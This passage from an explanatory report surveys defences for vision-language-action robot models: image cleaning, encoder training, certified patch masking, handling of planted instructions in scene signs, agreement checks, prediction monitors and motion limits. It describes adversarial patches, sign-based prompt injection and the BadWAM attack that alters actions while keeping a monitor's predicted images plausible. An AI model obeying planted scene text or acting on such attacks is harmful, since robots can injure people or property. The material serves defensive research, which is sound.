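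The evidence on malicious use is weaker still. The car and robot attacks described by Ismail, MotorBox and the University of Florida are all experiments or possible future attacks. Attacks outside research could have gone unnoticed, though. An attacker can remove a sign or switch off a laser within seconds, and an investigator who finds only a car that braked for no obvious reason could easily blame an ordinary fault.

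## Defences and what they stop

Developers can defend a robot at several points: the camera image, the model, the way the model treats text it reads, and the machinery that carries out its movements. A defence that stops patches designed without it in mind may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack to get around it.

| Defence | What it changes | Attacks it addresses | Cost in normal use | Against an adaptive attacker |
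|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image | The camera image | Small changes to the whole image, some patches | Lost detail | Probably weak |
| Training the vision encoder | The model | Patches | About 1.5 points more failures | Unclear |
| Certified masking | The image, over many runs of the model | Patches up to an assumed size | Slightly lower accuracy, dozens of extra runs | Proven, but only for image labels |
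| Treating scene text as information | How the planner uses words in the scene | Signs | The robot may ignore signs it should obey | Better against orders than against false facts |
| Agreement checks | Whether the robot starts or continues | Conflicts, some false labels | False alarms | The attacker may be able to force a stop |
| Checking the predicted future | Whether the robot carries out an action | Attacks that alter the prediction | Extra computation | Doubtful |
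| Force, speed and collision limits | The movement itself | Violent movements, whatever caused them | A slower, weaker robot | Strong, but only for those movements |

### Cleaning the camera image

The simplest defence alters every image before it reaches the model, in the hope of destroying the attacker's pattern while keeping the scene recognisable. Wang and colleagues tried four such methods on OpenVLA, with and without their own patches in view:

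- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, at quality settings from 50 down to 10.
- Bit-depth reduction, which leaves fewer shades of each colour. The strongest setting left 8 levels instead of 256.
- Median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of a surrounding square 3 to 9 pixels wide.
- Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their patches can escape most of these defences. The test was easy for the defences, because they don't describe optimising any patches with the cleaning step in place. An adaptive attacker could add that step to the optimisation loop, alongside the random rotations, and keep only patches that still work after cleaning.

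These methods are better suited to stopping attacks that change every pixel by a tiny amount. A shift of two or three colour levels usually disappears when the image is reduced to 8 levels. A patch can use the full range from black to white and contain shapes many pixels wide, so much of it remains after a 9-pixel blur. Whole-image attacks can be far more fragile, as tests with resized and padded images showed in the CrossMPI study.

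Cleaning also damages the rest of the picture. VLA-Fool used Gaussian noise alone as an attack, so a defender who adds too much noise could cause the same kind of failure.

Finding the patch and treating only that area would be less damaging. *RECLAIM* (2026) proposes a patch defence for robots that uses feedback from attention. Attention is a sensible signal because EDPA patches attract so much of it, but an adaptive attacker could optimise a patch to attract less. Removing the patch may also come too late. If an arm has already knocked over a bowl, for example, a clean next image is not enough to let it finish its task. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) is about adversarial effects that persist in VLAs.

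### Training the encoder to ignore patches

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, which introduced the EDPA patch, also describes a defence that changes the vision encoder. The encoder learns to produce nearly the same features whether or not a patch is in view. Training minimises

α · ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − α) · ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder, E the one in training, v a clean image and v′ the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, so the language model can stay unchanged. The second pulls the features of the patched image towards those of the clean one. The developers set α to 0.5, which gives the terms equal weight.

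The program optimises EDPA patches during training and uses every intermediate version as well as the finished ones. It also restarts the patch from random noise every 1,000 steps, because the encoder might otherwise learn to ignore one particular pattern. The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over LIBERO's four task sets.

| What is in view | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
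| No patch | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random-noise patch | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA patch | 100% | 65.8% |
| UPA patch | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| UADA patch | 97.4% | 78.3% |

Training makes the random patch almost harmless, but the optimised patches still raise the failure rate by 35 to 52 percentage points. The benefit also depends on the task. With an EDPA patch in view, the trained robot failed 39.4% of the Spatial tasks and 91.2% of the Long tasks. Without a patch, training raised the failure rate only slightly on average because the changes across tasks partly cancelled out. Failures rose by 3.8 points on Spatial and 5.3 on Object but fell by 4.1 on Goal.

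The main paper doesn't say whether the EDPA patches in the last column were newly optimised against the trained encoder. If they were made for the original encoder, an adaptive attacker would probably do better than 65.8%. The UADA result also suggests that stronger attacks are possible, since UADA causes more failures than EDPA using an objective that wasn't part of the encoder's training.

The developers also warn that a patch sometimes covers an important object, such as a bowl, in the training images. The second term of the loss then rewards the encoder for indicating that the bowl is present even though the patch hides it. That could make a robot more likely to reach for an object that is no longer there, although the study did not test this.

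### A guarantee against patches up to a given size

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, achieve this for image classifiers by covering parts of the image. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the program tries a square mask in 36 overlapping positions. The positions are close enough together that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The program then works as follows:

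1. Classify the image 36 times, once with each mask.
2. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
3. If they disagree, take each mask that produced a minority label and add a second mask in all 36 positions. If every result agrees with the minority label, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. In symbols, with F as the classifier, x as the clean image and y as the correct label,

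F(x · m₀ · m₁) = y for every pair of masks m₀ and m₁

If an attacker adds a patch, one of the first masks hides it completely and gives the right label, so the program can't return a unanimous wrong label at step 2. A wrong minority label can't pass step 3 either, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and break the agreement. If the right label is in the minority, it passes, because the first mask has already hidden the patch and every second mask also gives the right label. The proof holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and knows exactly how the defence works.

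On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the best version correctly classified 83.9% of unattacked images, compared with 84.8% for the same kind of model without the defence. The guarantee held for 62.1% of test images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and for 96.4% on an easier dataset with ten labels. Checking whether the guarantee holds for an image requires the correct label, so when the defence is in use, nobody can tell whether the guarantee covers the image from the camera.

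#### The assumed patch size

The masks have to be large enough for the patch the defender expects. For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, Xiang and colleagues set the step s between positions and the mask width m as

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

The patches in the EDPA tests were 50 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. With six positions along each side, s is 30 and m is 79, so one mask covers about 12% of the image and two can cover a quarter. A partly masked dog may still be identifiable in a photograph, but on a robot's worktop the masks could hide both the bowl and the gripper.

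The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker uses a larger patch than the defender assumed. The defender can assume a larger patch, but the guarantee then holds for fewer images. It holds for 46.1% of the ImageNet test set with a patch 64 pixels wide, and for 20.5% with one 112 pixels wide. In a smaller sample, preparing for every rectangle that covers up to 1% of the image, instead of only squares, reduced the share from 68.2% to 49.8%.

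A patch's size in the image is hard to predict on a robot because the camera moves. When a wrist camera halves its distance to a patch, the patch covers about four times as much of the image, so a printed square could start a task within the size the defence assumes and exceed it a second later.

The defence is also slow. With 36 masks it took 672 milliseconds per image, and a faster setting took 79 milliseconds but reduced the guaranteed share to 44.3%. OpenVLA runs about six times per second, so 36 runs one after another would take about six seconds per movement. If the answers disagree, the second round can bring the total to 1,296 runs. An attacker might therefore slow the robot down without changing its answer, although using several graphics cards in parallel would reduce the delay.

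*PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the same double masking to features inside the network instead of to the image, and lets the defender give up some protection for speed. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in one picture. This is closer to what a robot needs, but the output is still a set of labels.

#### From one label to a sequence of movements

The proof requires differently masked copies of a picture to produce exactly the same output. This is reasonable for labels, since masked copies of a dog picture can all produce "dog". But a robot shown two masked pictures of a worktop may produce movements of 0.20 and 0.21, which count as disagreement even though either movement would work. *CertVLA* (2026) argues that exact agreement is unsuitable for continuous blocks of actions in which each movement depends on the one before. A defender could accept movements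 that are close together, but would then need a new proof that small errors at each step cannot add up to a large one.

A guarantee for one image also does not cover later images. If it holds for 99% of camera frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it holds for every frame of a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Successive frames are similar, so the true figure could be quite different. A robot can often recover from one bad step, but one frame without the guarantee may be enough for a patch to move the arm somewhere the defender never tested.

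*CertVLA* proposes a certificate for robot policies that covers any visible change confined to a region of limited size, so the defender must still assume a limit on how much of the image an attacker can alter.

### Treating scene text as information

Cleaning and masking are poorly suited to signs because they would also stop the robot from reading useful ones. The defence has to change what the robot does with the words, and the basic rule is to treat text in the scene as information about the world, never as a command. If a kitchen robot sees a notice with an instruction to break a mug, the planner may record that the notice is there, but it still takes tasks only from the owner.

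Developers can put scene text in a separate, labelled part of the prompt, but tests by Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that this is weak protection by itself. Their simulated notices were already separate from the task, in the robot's list of observations, and a plausible notice still got the robot to carry out most of the attacker's steps. A stronger defence would be a separate program that rejects any planned action the owner's task doesn't require. This would be difficult to write for a general-purpose robot, because a task like "tidy the kitchen" could require almost any action.

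Nagaraja and colleagues also tested giving each robot its own call to the language model instead of describing all the robots in one prompt. This reduced the attack's success but did not eliminate it. Separate calls can limit how much a notice seen by one robot affects the others, but the notice's text still enters the prompt of the robot that reads it. The attackers in these tests didn't know how the system built its prompts, so the results don't show how well separate calls would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

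A planner that never follows instructions in scene text can still treat false claims in that text as true. The planners in the ESTI study usually did treat false claims as true. The rule would therefore need to cover how far the robot relies on written claims, as well as whether it follows written instructions.

A robot has to obey some signs. A car that did not act on a stop sign would be dangerous, and a delivery robot should turn back at a notice that closes a corridor. One compromise is to let scene text make the robot more cautious but never less. A sign could make it stop, slow down or avoid an area, but could not make it treat a roof as safe or take on a new task. This rule would block the signs that sent CHAI's drone to the wrong roof.

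With this compromise, an attacker can still stop a robot with a false closure notice. It also fails for legitimate signs that permit something unusual, such as a diversion that sends traffic onto the other side of the road. The robot could confirm those signs with a map or a person. Someone also has to decide which signs call for caution. If the model decides, an attacker can try to mislead it about that instead.

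### Checking that the image and the instruction agree

To catch conflicts between the image and the instruction, a program can check before the robot moves whether the scene contains what the instruction describes. If the owner asks for salad dressing and there is none on the table, the robot should stop or ask, instead of carrying on as the robot did in LIBERO-PRO's demonstrations. OpenVLA cannot output a question, so a separate model would have to make the check.

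A separate VLM could check the instruction against the image, but if it shares a vision encoder with the robot's model, the same patch may disturb both. Deng and colleagues found that telling a VLM which input to trust made little difference, so a prompt to rely on the image may not be enough. In a safer design, one model would list the objects in the image without receiving the instruction, and ordinary software would compare that list with the request. The instruction could not bias the list, though a patch or a false label still could.

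The check should also treat an unclear picture as a reason to stop, which the models in the RoboSpoof tests usually failed to do.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose an attacker interferes with one task in 1,000, and the check catches 90% of attacks but wrongly stops 2% of normal tasks. In 10,000 tasks, it would raise 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones. Staff would soon get used to dismissing alarms, including the real ones.

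An adaptive attacker may also want the robot to stop. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, detects a patch and raises an alert but does not recover the right label. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can make it raise an alert every time, which is a serious problem for a car with no human driver to take over. Detection is easier to guarantee than a correct label. Minority Reports could certify up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, but only with lower accuracy on clean images. When it and PatchCleanser had about the same clean accuracy, each certified roughly 60%.

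Whether stopping is acceptable depends on the robot. An arm with an empty gripper can wait for an answer, but a drone with a low battery can't wait for long, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

An agreement check also misses deceptions in which all the inputs match, such as a jar of salt labelled as sugar when the owner asks for sugar. RoboSpoof's edited images could pass the check for the same reason.

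### Comparing an action with the predicted future

If a robot uses a world action model, a monitor could check the model's predicted images before the robot acts and block the action if they show, for example, a glass falling off the table. In principle, this could catch the effects of a patch, a sign or conflicting inputs without identifying the cause. However, it requires extra computation, and some world action models save time by learning from predictions during training but not producing any in use.

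Li, Yang and Wang (2026) tested in *BadWAM* whether small changes to the camera image could alter a robot's action while leaving the model's predicted future much the same. At the study's default attack strength, task success fell most, from 96.5% to 43.1%, on a model that outputs no prediction for a monitor to inspect. On two models that do output one, an attack that also tried to preserve the prediction cut success from 98.1% to 63.0% and from 98.4% to 67.0%. A predicted future that looks right is therefore not enough to show that the robot's next action is safe.

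The size of the problem is less certain. Random noise of the same strength reduced success to 71.0% and 75.2% on the same two models, so optimising the attack added only about 8 points to each drop. Trying to preserve the predicted images reduced their average change by only about 7%, from 14.01 with an attack that ignored them to 13.04. Li and colleagues did not run a monitor, so it is unclear whether either change would have set off an alarm. The attack was entirely digital and took place in simulation, and the attacker controlled the camera feed and queried the model repeatedly before each new plan.

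Li and colleagues argue that the important thing is whether the prediction matches the action. A monitor could test this by using a separate model of the arm to calculate where the chosen movements would take it, then comparing that position with the predicted images. Their experiments don't show how well this would work. If the attack distorts the action and the prediction in the same way, the two will still match.

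### Limits outside the model

The last defence is a separate controller between the model and the motors that enforces limits on every movement, without trying to correct the model. Wang and colleagues divide such measures by whether they act before or after a collision. The first group includes limits on force and speed (for which they cite the industrial robot standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066), safety zones, and software that predicts where people will move. The second group detects contact and responds, for example by stopping the arm.

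A speed limit shows how this works. If the model requests a velocity v and the limit is v_max, the controller sends the motors

v · min(1, v_max / ‖v‖)

A speed limit caps the arm's speed without changing its direction. If the model outputs a speed of 2 metres per second and the limit is 0.25, the arm moves at an eighth of that speed, with a sixty-fourth of the kinetic energy. This could greatly reduce the danger of the wild swings that UADA patches caused, but the robot would still fail its task.

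An adaptive attacker gains little from knowing about a fixed speed or force limit, because the controller that enforces it doesn't process the image or the instruction. If safety zones rely on cameras to find people, an attacker can try to deceive those cameras too. In normal use, these defences slow the robot's work and reduce how hard it can lift or press.

Li and colleagues tested their attacks only in simulation. They write that testing such attacks on a real robot would require an independent safety layer, conservative limits on motion and force, and supervision suited to the hardware.

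These limits were designed mainly to prevent accidents such as an arm hitting a worker, and they restrict how the robot moves regardless of the purpose. An arm can move slowly and gently, without touching anyone, while it heats a can of compressed air (one of the tasks in Robocurve's RoboHarm tests), puts a knife in a microwave or pours one dangerous chemical into another. A force that is harmless with a blunt gripper can cause a serious wound if the gripper holds a knife. The limits also can't prevent harm from a robot that stops when it should act.

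Developers could add rules for particular objects, such as a lower force limit whenever the robot holds something sharp. But these rules depend on identifying what is in the gripper. If the controller uses the camera and the robot's own model for this, an attacker can try to deceive it in the same way as the rest of the system. A tool holder that detects when a knife is missing would avoid this problem, but only for knives that the developers had thought to keep in the holder.
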